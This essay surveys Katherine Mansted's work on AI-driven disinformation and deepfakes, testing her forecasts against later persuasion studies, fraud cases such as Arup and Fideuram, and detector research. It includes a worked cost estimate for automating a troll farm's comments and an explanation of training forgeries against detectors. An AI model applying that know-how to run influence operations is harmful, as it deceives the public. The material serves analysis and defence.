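# Katherine Mansted on AI-enabled disinformation and deepfakes as security threats

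## The first warnings, 2018 and 2019

Katherine Mansted is an Australian national-security analyst who has written and spoken since 2018 about how artificial intelligence changes the cost of disinformation, the amount a state can produce and whom it reaches. She has been a commercial solicitor, an associate to a judge of Australia's High Court and an adviser to an Australian government minister. She holds a master's degree in public policy from Harvard, where she was also a fellow of the Belfer Center, a research centre for security and international affairs. She led the public policy team at the Australian National University's (ANU) National Security College. Two undated profiles, the ANU National Security College's *Katherine Mansted* and the United States Studies Centre's *Katherine Mansted*, list her as Executive Director of Cyber Intelligence at CyberCX, a large cyber security company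 in Australia and New Zealand, where she heads the global intelligence practice. She is also a senior fellow at the ANU.

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, while misinformation is false content that people pass on without that intent. An influence operation is an organised, often covert effort to change what people in another country believe or decide. It often relies on inauthentic accounts, which are social media accounts whose supposed owner does not exist or does not run them. Those run by software are called bots. A deepfake is video, image, audio or text forged with deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. A cheap fake is a forgery made with ordinary editing, such as slowing down a real video. Mansted's early papers mostly use a broader term, information operation, for any use of information to "influence, disrupt, corrupt, or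 usurp" decision-making within a state. This includes using true information, such as by leaking a politician's genuine emails.

### Glass houses

Mansted wrote both early papers with Eric Rosenbach, who was co-director of the Belfer Center, so the views in them are joint. In *Can Democracy Survive in the Information Age?*, Rosenbach and Mansted (2018) explain why less powerful states had begun to attack the United States through its own public debate. They argue that an information operation, like China's island building in the South China Sea, advances a state's aims without crossing the line that would bring a serious American response.

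They write that democracies look to their adversaries like digital "glass houses", and they name four weaknesses. Citizens get their facts from social media and a round-the-clock news cycle that no trusted institution filters. Election campaigns are long, especially in the United States, which gives a foreign service time to plan and adjust. Technology companies hold enormous amounts of data about citizens and feel little responsibility for national security. And government struggles to oversee a field partly in private hands. Their example of this last weakness is the run-up to the 2016 US election, when nobody put together in time what different groups knew. Intelligence officials knew that Russia had tried out many of its tools on Ukraine's 2014 election, academic researchers had described similar tools in Syria, and campaign staff knew that Google and Facebook advertised their power over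 voters.

Rosenbach and Mansted then suggest that authoritarian states may prove more vulnerable than democracies in the long run. In a democracy, many independent people and organisations spread trusted information and debunk propaganda, so the system can absorb a failure. A government that controls the internet centrally is "brittle", because one gap in its censorship may threaten its hold on power. It is also aggressive, because it takes foreign journalism and activism for hostile incursions, so they expect most attempts at international rules against information operations to fail. Part of their policy advice, especially on deterrence, rests on the claim that authoritarian states are vulnerable, but they support it less well than the four weaknesses. They quote a 2017 Chinese strategy document that ties the party's long-term survival to mastering the internet, and they cite a 2015 Chinese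 attack on GitHub, a code-hosting site that carried tools for evading censorship. This is good evidence that rulers fear a breach, but much weaker evidence that a breach would bring one of them down.

### Three forecasts about AI

In 2018, human operatives still wrote disinformation posts, and human trolls and simple software spread them. Rosenbach and Mansted thought the platforms could catch most of the software because it behaved predictably. They expected AI to change this through personalised content, automated bots and forged media.

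Personalisation depends on data, and they predicted that by 2020 some 20 billion internet-connected sensors would be collecting it from wearable devices, home appliances and city infrastructure. An adversary could build, buy or steal a profile of nearly every citizen, then use machine learning to infer missing details such as personality, political and religious beliefs, sexual preference or current emotions. The adversary could then pick out the people most open to influence and send each one a message tailored to their needs and weaknesses. This tactic would be hard to counter because few others would see the message and it would soon disappear. Russian operatives had already tried a crude version by posting divisive content to Facebook groups of both supporters and detractors of Black Lives Matter. The forecast combines two separate claims, that AI will find susceptible people and that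 tailoring a message makes it more persuasive.

Rosenbach and Mansted argued that influence operations would need far fewer people once bots could write original text and adapt to the mood of whoever they were talking to. At the time, Chinese government operatives were flooding social media with an estimated 488 million posts a year, and Russia's troll farms had hundreds of staff. Rosenbach and Mansted's economic argument, taken from a 2017 Atlantic Council report by Matt Chessen, was that once a piece of AI software is in circulation, adding one more bot or influencing one more citizen costs almost nothing. A human would still set the objective, but the bots would choose the tactics by trying messages, measuring in real time which ones worked and adjusting their methods.

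Rosenbach and Mansted also warned about forged audio and video. High-quality recordings counted as strong evidence in courts and newsrooms, and experts thought realistic video forgeries were between a few months and several years away. Software for faking a voice was already online and easy to use if the forger had enough recordings of the speaker. Rosenbach and Mansted considered small changes to a real recording more insidious than wholly invented footage. Politicians have since become a common target. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) classifies 112 cases, 58 of which misrepresented the actions or views of high-profile politicians, most often through AI-generated video or audio that impersonated them. These figures do not measure how many people believed the forgeries.

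In February 2018, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned of a "looming crisis" on the website Lawfare. The worry is that if forgeries become common, people may stop trusting even true recordings. Dishonest people could then dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage now called the liar's dividend. Rosenbach and Mansted were calmer than others in the field, writing that they were "more sanguine about this risk". The web had come to require security certificates for trusted sites, and they expected certificates for genuine audio and video to develop in the same way, perhaps with blockchain technology (a shared, tamper-resistant ledger) to guard against forged certificates.

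They had two reservations. Forgery would improve before the certificates arrived, and adversaries would exploit the gap. Even after the gap closed, a forged recording could do harm in an international crisis or a bitter political dispute, where news spreads fast and leaders must decide quickly. They gave no date for the end of the gap, and their optimism depends on a loose analogy with websites. A browser checks a site's certificate automatically, whereas a video passes through many apps and people before it reaches a viewer.

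### A deadline and poisoned data

The second paper, *The Geopolitics of Information* (2019), has a wider subject, the competition between states for data and the technology to use it. In a single sentence, Rosenbach and Mansted repeated the AI forecasts and added a timeframe of five years, which ended in May 2024. By then, they wrote, propagandists would be able to run mass influence campaigns "on auto-pilot", aim them at the people most vulnerable to manipulation, use digital feedback to improve them continuously, and generate fake audio and visual material cheaply. They also expected computers to converse more naturally and persuasively at scale, and concluded that ordinary citizens' personal data would gain strategic value for foreign states.

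Besides propaganda, the paper describes attacks on the data behind automated decisions. Software increasingly helped to decide what people saw in their news feeds, who got a loan or insurance, and even some preliminary government and judicial matters. An attacker who corrupts the data these systems receive also corrupts their decisions, perhaps without anyone who relies on them knowing. Rosenbach and Mansted called this data "food poisoning". Their early example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant while feeding false readings to the monitoring software to hide the attack. Stuxnet illustrates the concealment better than the kind of harm they had in mind, because it sabotaged industrial controls rather than misleading an algorithm that was choosing between people or policies.

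They added that such an attack could do damage even if it failed. If people merely believed that someone had tampered with the data, they could lose confidence in a market, a government or democracy. A similar argument about forged video had not worried them seven months earlier, and they did not explain why corrupted data should threaten trust more than corrupted recordings.

### Testing the persuasion forecast

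The forecasts depend on machines being able to change minds as well as write text. In 2018 that was a guess. The best test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team ran four experiments on large language models (LLMs), with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. LLMs are the text-producing kind of generative AI, which creates new text, images, audio or video on request.

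In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group had a neutral, non-political chat. Compared with that group, the AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. Randomly recruited laypeople managed 4.7, professional canvassers 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3. The debaters had picked the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They did not improve significantly after two further four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

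The AI's advantage was the volume of its writing. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely tracked how far opinion moved. The more important result for disinformation is that inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

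People's behaviour also changed, at least when the stakes were small. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Hackenburg and other colleagues had earlier reported sizeable effects on political behaviour in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), though the fact-heavy style that works best on opinions was less effective there at getting people to act.

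Most of the change in opinion wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later, 1.9 points of the original 12.9 remained. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), on an earlier experiment by a team Hackenburg also led, found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. A foreign service that wanted to swing an election would have to reach people shortly before the vote or keep talking to them, and it is not yet known whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Votes also seem harder to change than opinions. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported on an experiment before the 2024 US election in which chatbots shifted people's feelings about the opposing candidate by roughly two to four points but seldom changed how they planned to vote.

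All of these participants had agreed to a conversation, which an influence operation cannot count on. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to covert persuasion. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation openly meant to persuade them. The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably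 overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users listen to an argument.

That seriously weakens the case for silent mass manipulation, though it covers only one route. The chatbot could discuss the policy only if its user raised it, so the tiny effect may be due as much to rare exposure as to weak arguments. The bots that Rosenbach and Mansted described would join public debates and start conversations themselves.

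They would still need somebody to listen, which makes the prediction of almost zero cost doubtful. Writing one more message now costs next to nothing, but reaching one more person still costs money. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separated getting a message to voters from getting them to accept it. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, they put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with an LLM, against $100 with traditional campaigning. Newer models may widen that gap. When Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 people, the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But Simon regards attention as the real bottleneck, and Tadepalli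 (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. That conclusion is hard to check for covert operations, because their organisers try to hide the evidence.

Tailoring is the part of the 2018 forecast with the weakest support. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covered more than 42,000 people and 19 models. In Simon's summary, fitting the answers to a person's attitudes and demographics "did not do very much", while filling them with facts did. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that targeted messages changed attitudes, but not much more than a single generic message. They also found little benefit from interactive conversation, whereas in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a static message. Work on conspiracy beliefs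 also favours facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers told an AI to supply relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade, and belief still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when the AI was trying to persuade. An AI that could not use evidence and reasoned argument did far worse.

*Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars and environmental attitudes, offers some evidence on the other side, citing earlier work in which psychologically tailored messages worked better than generic ones. Rosenbach and Mansted were writing about psychological tailoring, including the use of emotions read in real time, and adjusting a message for someone's age and opinions is a poor test of that. Their other claim about profiles, that machines would find the few people most open to influence, is even harder to judge from these experiments, because the average effect across thousands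 of paid volunteers can be small even if some of them changed their views a lot.

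## The 2020 report on weaponised deepfakes

In 2018 Rosenbach and Mansted predicted that software would write original propaganda, and by April 2020 anyone could try it. That month the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, published Smith and Mansted's *Weaponised deep fakes* (2020), with a foreword written by GPT-2, an early language model from the American company OpenAI. Hannah Smith, an ASPI researcher, and Mansted generated the text by copying one sentence about deepfakes into a free website. The foreword and a fake portrait to go with it took them about five minutes to produce. The text is fluent, but its flaws show on a second reading. It gives an unsourced statistic that one photo in five is fraudulent, and it closes with "I've never been more sure of this point than today" without making clear what the point is.

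Mansted co-wrote the report, which presents joint views. Besides text, it covers six kinds of forged images and audio: swapped faces, faces that copy someone else's expressions, lips matched to new words, bodies that copy another person's movements, images generated from scratch and cloned voices. Free phone apps could already make some of these.

Smith and Mansted explain the technology through the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of forging pictures of the White House. One network, the generator, starts by producing random noise. The other, the discriminator, receives these pictures along with real photographs and tries to sort the fake from the real, which is easy at first. After each round, the generator uses the result to adjust its settings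 and produce something more likely to pass, while the discriminator gets better at sorting. After thousands or even millions of rounds, neither improves any further, and the fakes look like photographs. The design also helps forgers beat detection, because they can put a newly released detector in the discriminator's place and train against it. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, have since replaced GANs for most images and video, while LLMs produce the text, as GPT-2 already did for the 2020 report's foreword.

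### Good enough

Smith and Mansted argue that a fake usually needs only to be "good enough", because its message, context and audience often matter more than its polish. Their main example is a cheap fake from May 2019, a video in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed to slur her words at a news conference. Someone had slowed a genuine recording to 75 per cent of its speed and adjusted the pitch so that her voice sounded normal. Experts and some ordinary viewers quickly spotted the trick, but the video still went viral, and her opponents used it to argue that she was unfit for office. Six months earlier, the White House press secretary had tweeted an edited clip that made the CNN journalist Jim Acosta look aggressive, to justify denying him a press pass.

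These examples are awkward for a report about AI because, if a slowed-down recording is effective, deep learning adds little to the harm that one forger can do with one video. Smith and Mansted answer that deep learning automates the work, so people with very little skill can make passable forgeries quickly and in bulk. On this view, the danger comes mainly from the number of forgeries and from their use in places where nobody looks closely. Smith and Mansted also show that the Pelosi video spread and was useful to her opponents, but not that it changed anyone's opinion of her.

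"Katie Jones", a fake LinkedIn profile that journalists exposed in 2019, is a better example of what AI adds. Intelligence operatives allegedly created it, probably to collect information about the professional networks of people in security. Her face came from an image generator, so a suspicious contact could not find an original online, as they might have with a stolen photograph. Technical analysis of the picture showed that the profile was fake, and so did asking her supposed employer, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, whether she worked there. Such a profile can still be useful if few of the people it contacts check.

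Cheap fakes have remained common even though AI video is now easy to make. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, false footage of the war flooded social media. According to Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran*, some of it was AI-generated, but some came from video games and unrelated conflicts, including the war in Ukraine.

### Crime

Smith and Mansted sorted the threats into four areas: crime, propaganda, military deception and loss of trust in institutions. They expected deepfakes to worsen existing problems in all four areas rather than create new ones.

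The report's main criminal case dates from March 2019, when fraudsters used AI to imitate an executive's voice and persuaded the head of a UK energy firm to transfer €220,000. It was the first reported use of a deepfake in a cybercrime. The report also warns that forged faces could fool facial recognition systems and that a fake video might be used for economic sabotage. In 2013, the US stock market briefly plunged after hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a single tweet saying that an explosion had injured President Obama. The report mentions non-consensual pornography only in passing, although it cites an estimate that 90 per cent of deepfakes were pornographic.

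The sums stolen have since grown much larger. Mashabane (2026), in *Deepfake attacks surge as criminals target trust, not systems*, reports a security manager's account of how the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million. An employee in its finance department had joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and other executives were all fake.

In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message, seemingly from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. The fraudsters then phoned to confirm the instruction, using the cloned voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm. The chairman had his finance department send €95 million abroad, more than 400 times the loss in the 2019 case. The bank quickly noticed irregularities and more than half the money came back,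 but about €36 million is still missing, according to the unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

American prosecutors allege that others have used much the same method on a large scale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three men over the theft of $129 million. "Super intelligence" here means imitating people with AI. The group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, according to the indictment as described in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Someone in accounting would get an email from the supposed CEO asking for help with a confidential deal. A phone or video call followed, in which AI imitated the CEO's voice and sometimes face.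 A fake lawyer then told the employee where to wire the money. One defendant allegedly played the lawyer from a handwritten script.

Cases like these make the news because they are large, so they are weak evidence of how often such frauds succeed. But they fit the "good enough" argument well. The cloned voice was one part of an old confidence trick that also relied on rank, secrecy and a respectable second person to vouch for the first.

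### Propaganda, and what it costs

Smith and Mansted's main worry about propaganda was text. They expected text generators to help take people "out of the loop", which CyberCX later reported in a network of accounts it named Green Cicada. Comments on news articles and social media are suited to automation because readers tolerate mistakes in them. In a study of public comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme, every participant mistook one machine-written comment for a person's. Fake comments also make a post look popular, which can raise it in the rankings that decide what other people see. These uses suit what researchers call the Russian model of propaganda, which relies on volume and speed to overwhelm and divide people, with little regard for consistency. *Deep fakes will exacerbate challenges Australia already faces in the digital age* (2020), an article in The Strategist that accompanied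 the report, adds a Chinese example in which government-funded researchers had outlined a system that would read a news article, extract its main points and post "attention-maximising" comments.

The report's evidence on the cost of disinformation is the example of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm that interfered in the 2016 US election. The agency budgeted about US$1.25 million a month for the interference, and its workers allegedly had to post 135 comments of at least 200 characters in each 12-hour shift. Smith and Mansted write that AI could significantly lower the cost of such work, but they do not estimate by how much.

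The table below is the writer's own calculation. It uses the agency's 2014 staff of 600, AI prices from August 2023, and the cost of a human-written post given in Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word that averages about four characters in English.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| One worker, one shift | 27,000 characters, about 6,750 tokens |
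| 600 workers, 30 days | 2.43 million comments, about 122 million tokens |
| Price at Cohere's rate ($15 per million tokens) | about $1,800 |
| Price at GPT-4's rate ($60 per million tokens) | about $7,300 |
| GPT-4, if it also reads 1,000 tokens before each comment | about $153,000 |
| Human writers, at 44 cents a post | about $1.07 million |

Generating a month's text with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, would have cost about 0.6 per cent of the agency's monthly budget. Using a model that first reads the article or thread it is replying to would cost much more, but still about an eighth of the budget. These estimates are high because models as good as the 2023 version of GPT-4 have become far cheaper, and because the 600 staff must have included managers and technicians who wrote no comments.

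The calculation assumes that nobody checks the output. In 2023 Musser thought that most campaigns would still want a person to approve each post, which makes that person's time the main expense. AI then saves money roughly when α × p exceeds 1, where α is the number of drafts a person can review in the time it takes to write one post, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. If an editor can review five drafts in that time, AI saves money when more than one in five is usable. Musser estimated that a highly reliable model could cut the cost of producing content by up to 70 per cent, well below the 99 per cent implied by the table for full automation. Better models narrow the difference because they need less checking.

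The table also leaves out the cost of creating and maintaining fake accounts, building an audience and avoiding removal by platforms. For some operations, this work may cost more than the writing. An operator can replace a deleted comment for a fraction of a cent, but needs months to rebuild an account with a convincing history and real followers.

Smith and Mansted also predicted that lower costs would bring in new actors, and had extremist organisations in mind. In the Iran war, however, many of the newcomers wanted money. In *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war*, Ward (2026) traces the false content partly to states and partly to individuals seeking clicks and revenue. X, formerly Twitter, pays users according to how many people see their posts, so a post about an invented missile strike can earn money even if nobody believes it.

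### Military deception

Smith and Mansted thought it unlikely that a forgery would be good enough to deceive experts and change the course of a war, an election or a trial, as many people feared. They argued that informed audiences are more likely to use detection tools, look for corroborating evidence, consider where the material came from and think before acting. They made an exception for emergencies, when stakes are high and time is short. Forged footage could then mislead commanders about what was happening on the ground, or a fake video of soldiers committing war crimes could provoke violent retaliation.

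An early test came in March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms was briefly visible on a Ukrainian news site, then spread on Telegram and the Russian network VKontakte. Byman and colleagues call it the first high-profile use of a deepfake in an armed conflict. The crisis was as fast and dangerous as any that Smith and Mansted could have had in mind, but the fake failed. Zelensky's office, which had warned before the war that such a video might appear, disowned it immediately, and Ukraine fought on. The fake was easy to refute because Zelensky was alive, in constant contact with the public, and had been saying the opposite for days. A fake of a distant event would be harder to refute without such a witness to deny it.

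The Iran war produced many fakes of that harder kind. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Information Disorder and Irregular Warfare* describes videos of the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln sinking and of fires in Tel Aviv, and Brookings mentions satellite images of invented damage to American bases. The New York Times identified more than 110 separate AI fakes in two weeks, which together drew millions of views, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI War Fakes Create Chaos On Social Media During Israel-Iran Conflict*. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact checked the carrier video much as Smith and Mansted had said experts would. It found no credible report of a sinking, then compared the lines on the ship's deck with those in real photographs, which did not match. An expert it quoted warned that fakes were getting harder for even experienced people to identify. None of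 these accounts describes a commander or a government acting on a forgery, though a military that had done so would have good reason to hide it.

Some specialists made the opposite mistake. According to Brookings, several researchers have documented cases in which open-source investigators, who verify events from publicly available material, used supposed AI detectors to dismiss authentic images. Smith and Mansted list detection tools first among the things that protect an expert audience, but in these cases the tools made that audience less reliable.

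The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan gives better support to the exception for fast crises. Irregular Warfare Initiative recounts that Indian television channels picked up false claims online and reported that Indian forces had entered Pakistan, although professional newsrooms normally have the means to check such claims. This is evidence about haste more than about deepfakes, because false claims can spread without forged video.

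The Fideuram fraud is harder to reconcile with the idea that experts are safe outside emergencies. The chairman of a private bank is well informed, has expert staff, and has every reason to check before moving €95 million. The fraudsters invented the urgency, and when he might have looked for corroboration, they supplied that too, in the lawyer's voice. A forger can create an emergency for a single victim with a text message, but Smith and Mansted wrote as though emergencies were rare and arose independently of the forger.

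### Loss of trust

In 2018, Rosenbach and Mansted were calm about the danger that forgeries would make people distrust real recordings. In the 2020 report, loss of trust is one of the four main threats, and the article in The Strategist calls it "arguably the biggest risk". Neither text explains the change. Mansted had a different co-author by then, so her own view may not have changed, but there was also a new case to consider.

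At the end of 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, released a video address to answer public speculation about his health. His opponents dismissed it as a deepfake, and part of the military soon attempted a coup. Smith and Mansted write that the allegation was false and may have helped to provoke the coup attempt. Byman and colleagues are less certain that the video was genuine. Bongo's stilted, expressionless delivery could have been a sign of forgery or of illness, and they suggest that this uncertainty may have led each side to draw its own conclusions. On either account, the suspicion of a deepfake could do damage even if nobody had made one. The report's other example is much weaker. In 2018 a Belgian party released a video in which a forged Donald Trump urged Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. The party included a disclaimer, though only in English, and Smith and Mansted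 found no evidence that the video affected the Belgian election.

The 2020 report connects the Gabon case to the liar's dividend, a term it uses for the way that debunking false material can make people distrust all sources. Chesney and Citron use the term for a liar's ability to dismiss real evidence. If debunking spreads distrust, fact-checkers should choose their targets carefully, whereas a politician who lies about real evidence gives them a reason to check more. The Gabon case fits neither definition neatly, since the president's critics gained from calling the video fake.

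Something similar happened to the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in March 2026. Grok, the chatbot built into X, labelled videos of him as deepfakes, which fed rumours about his whereabouts. Social media posts then claimed that an AI video proved he was dead. Tuquero's *False war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran* rated that claim "Pants on Fire" for PolitiFact. Political opponents had made the deepfake accusation in Gabon, whereas here a tool that people were using to check the facts helped spread it.

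Brookings' count of Community Notes, the corrections and context that X users propose for each other's posts, gives some idea of how common such suspicions have become. Around the 2024 US election, 1.5 per cent of notes mentioned AI, compared with 7 to 8 per cent in the early weeks of the Iran war. More than 5,000 such notes have been written since the fighting began. The count overstates the number of deepfakes because it includes any note containing a word such as "bot", and the users who wrote the notes may have been wrong, so it is better evidence that users suspect AI than that the posts are fake.

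## The countermeasures and what became of them

In October 2018 Rosenbach and Mansted put deterrence first. They wanted the American president and other senior leaders to declare that any information attack or cyberattack on the United States or its allies would bring a counterattack. Mansted's recommendations on deepfakes, written with Hannah Smith in April 2020, covered detection tools, public habits and ways to prove that a recording is genuine, but did not mention retaliation.

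### Threatening states

Rosenbach and Mansted argued that without a declared threat of retaliation, adversaries decide for themselves when an operation is worth the consequences. They said the American response could use any tool of foreign policy but should always include an information operation, because authoritarian governments fear losing control of what their citizens see. That fear is enough for deterrence, so it matters less here whether a breach of that control would actually bring such a government down. Rosenbach and Mansted admitted that the United States was not organised to respond this way and would probably need a joint task force of intelligence agencies, military commands and the Department of Homeland Security.

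Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. In 2016 American intelligence agencies had clear information about Vladimir Putin's intentions but little about the networks of bots and false personas his services were using. Rosenbach and Mansted proposed an early-warning system that would draw on technology companies and private threat intelligence firms, the kind of business Mansted later joined. They thought the best way to counter an information operation was to name the culprit publicly and reply with facts. Emmanuel Macron's campaign did so in 2017, within hours of a mass leak of emails. In Germany, Angela Merkel warned the public about possible Russian interference, and many experts believed this helped dissuade Russia from leaking data stolen from the German parliament in 2015. The evidence for this is thin, since Russia may have had other reasons not to leak the data.

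The remaining 2018 proposals concerned American companies. Congress would require the same disclosures for political advertisements on social media as for those in traditional media. Platforms would label bots run by foreign actors, let users block them, and change the algorithms that promote controversial posts because such posts attract clicks. A national data protection law would make it harder for foreign services to steal the profiles they needed to target people.

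In their 2019 paper for the Belfer Center, Rosenbach and Mansted called privacy a national security priority. Hackers had stolen the digital health records of Singapore's prime minister in 2018, and China had taken personal information on four million people who had undergone US government security checks. These cases support their argument about espionage and blackmail, but their argument about propaganda looks weaker now, because tailoring messages to individuals has added so little in most of the persuasion experiments.

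They had also become more careful about retaliation. They wrote that cyber operations should disrupt an adversary's networks and technical systems "rather than relying on counter-propaganda or manipulation". They kept the deterrent threat but said leaders should not pursue it lightly, and that thresholds and escalation needed more study. A government that already sees foreign journalism as an attack might well escalate if another state openly threatened its control of information.

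### Preparing the public

Mansted was already recommending resilience measures in her own study of Australia, the Belfer Center's *The Public Square in the Digital Age*, which appeared in June 2018, four months before the first joint paper. Only four of its 15 recommendations concerned deterrence. Others were to educate the public and politicians, keep the national media independent and well funded, and introduce certification standards for audio-visual records. She supported retaliation, but said that Australia should never run clandestine or deceptive operations of its own and should answer covert influence openly. She also kept the idea that authoritarian states are fragile, which gave Mansted (2020), *Strong Yet Brittle*, its title a month after the deepfake report. Much of her apparent shift from deterrence to resilience probably comes from the change of co-author and country, since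 the United States can threaten retaliation more credibly than Australia can.

In a 2018 article, republished by Open Forum as *The public square*, Mansted called cyber capabilities, early-warning systems and new platform laws essential but insufficient. She argued that Australia would also need well-funded journalists, researchers, cooperation between political parties, and a prepared public.

*Engaging the public to counter foreign interference*, which Mansted published in The Strategist in December 2019, recommended more frequent public attribution, based on consistent principles. People under bombardment know they are being attacked, and this may unite them. A covert digital operation largely avoids that risk for the attacker, because its targets may not know who is responsible, or even that anything has happened. Mansted also argued that people would be more likely to trust a judgement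 made in a crisis if they had already seen how agencies assess responsibility in ordinary cases. In the joint paper, attribution served mainly to shame and deter foreign governments, but in this article its main audience was Australian citizens.

She also thought the public deserved a say because it bears the costs. When Australia effectively barred the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from its 5G network, consumers and businesses paid for protection against a risk that might never materialise. Security policy made without public support could deepen the divisions that adversaries try to exploit. The same month, Mansted published a short policy paper on the subject, *Activating People Power to Counter Foreign Interference and Coercion* (2019). She has also testified before parliamentary committees, including the Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security, according to the ANU National Security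 College.

### Detection

In 2020 Smith and Mansted judged that detectors were losing an "arms race" with the makers of sophisticated deepfakes. They still wanted governments to fund research and require platforms to use detectors to label forgeries. They expected detectors to be most useful to courts, police, governments and large companies, which have reasons to check a recording and have time to do it except during a crisis or a breaking story. Detection can only partly counter propaganda, which spreads through emotion among people who may not care much whether it is real.

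Detectors were still unreliable five years later. In March 2025 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, warned of major flaws in them after a study with international partners. Generated faces, swapped faces and copied expressions, all of which Smith and Mansted had described in 2020, had evaded detectors. CSIRO's Sharif Abuadbba, quoted in New England Times' *Deepfakes harder to detect spurring election concerns* (2025), said that detection must consider meaning and context as well as appearance. According to Roth and Gotsis's *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (2026), the British government found in March 2026 that developers lacked good training data, measured performance inconsistently and claimed high accuracy without independent evaluation.

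A detector that is respectably accurate in a laboratory can also be useless on a platform. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 of a million videos are deepfakes, and that a detector classifies 95 per cent of both real and fake videos correctly. It would catch 9,500 fakes but also flag 49,500 real videos, so about five of every six flags would be wrong. A court can look for other evidence about a disputed recording before trusting the result, but a platform that labels videos automatically cannot do that for each one. This is a good reason to doubt Smith and Mansted's proposal for compulsory labelling, though not their advice about who should use the tools. Newsrooms and election officials have started to take up detection tools, as they suggested. The BBC is developing its own detector, and British media reported in January 2026 that officials would pilot detection software for the Scottish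 and Welsh elections.

Smith and Mansted also warned that debunking can backfire by spreading false content or making it seem legitimate. They based this on a 2018 paper by the legal scholars Chesney and Citron, not on an experiment of their own. Later evidence on fact-checking is more hopeful. Roth and Gotsis describe a 2025 experiment by Dan in which particularly toxic deepfakes substantially damaged politicians' reputations, and journalists' fact checks greatly reduced or even eliminated the damage. Factual rebuttals also succeeded in *Just the Facts*. Neither result settles whether repeatedly seeing fakes exposed makes people trust genuine news less.

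Even if fact-checking works, it is hard to fund. Maley's *Managing electoral disinformation* reports that an Australian fact-checking service run by the public broadcaster ABC and RMIT University closed in June 2024 after 11 years. Meta, which had funded several Australian fact-checkers, has begun to withdraw from such programmes, first in the United States.

### Behavioural change

Smith and Mansted wrote that "seeing is still believing" and called for awareness campaigns to teach people to consider a recording's source and context. They also wanted governments to support local and national news, push platforms to verify more accounts under stricter checks, and decide in advance which channels to use in an emergency. People could then find a reliable answer quickly even if they could not judge a fake themselves. The Australian Electoral Commission was already running its "Stop and Consider"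 campaign before the 2019 federal election, and expanded it to cover AI for the 2025 election.

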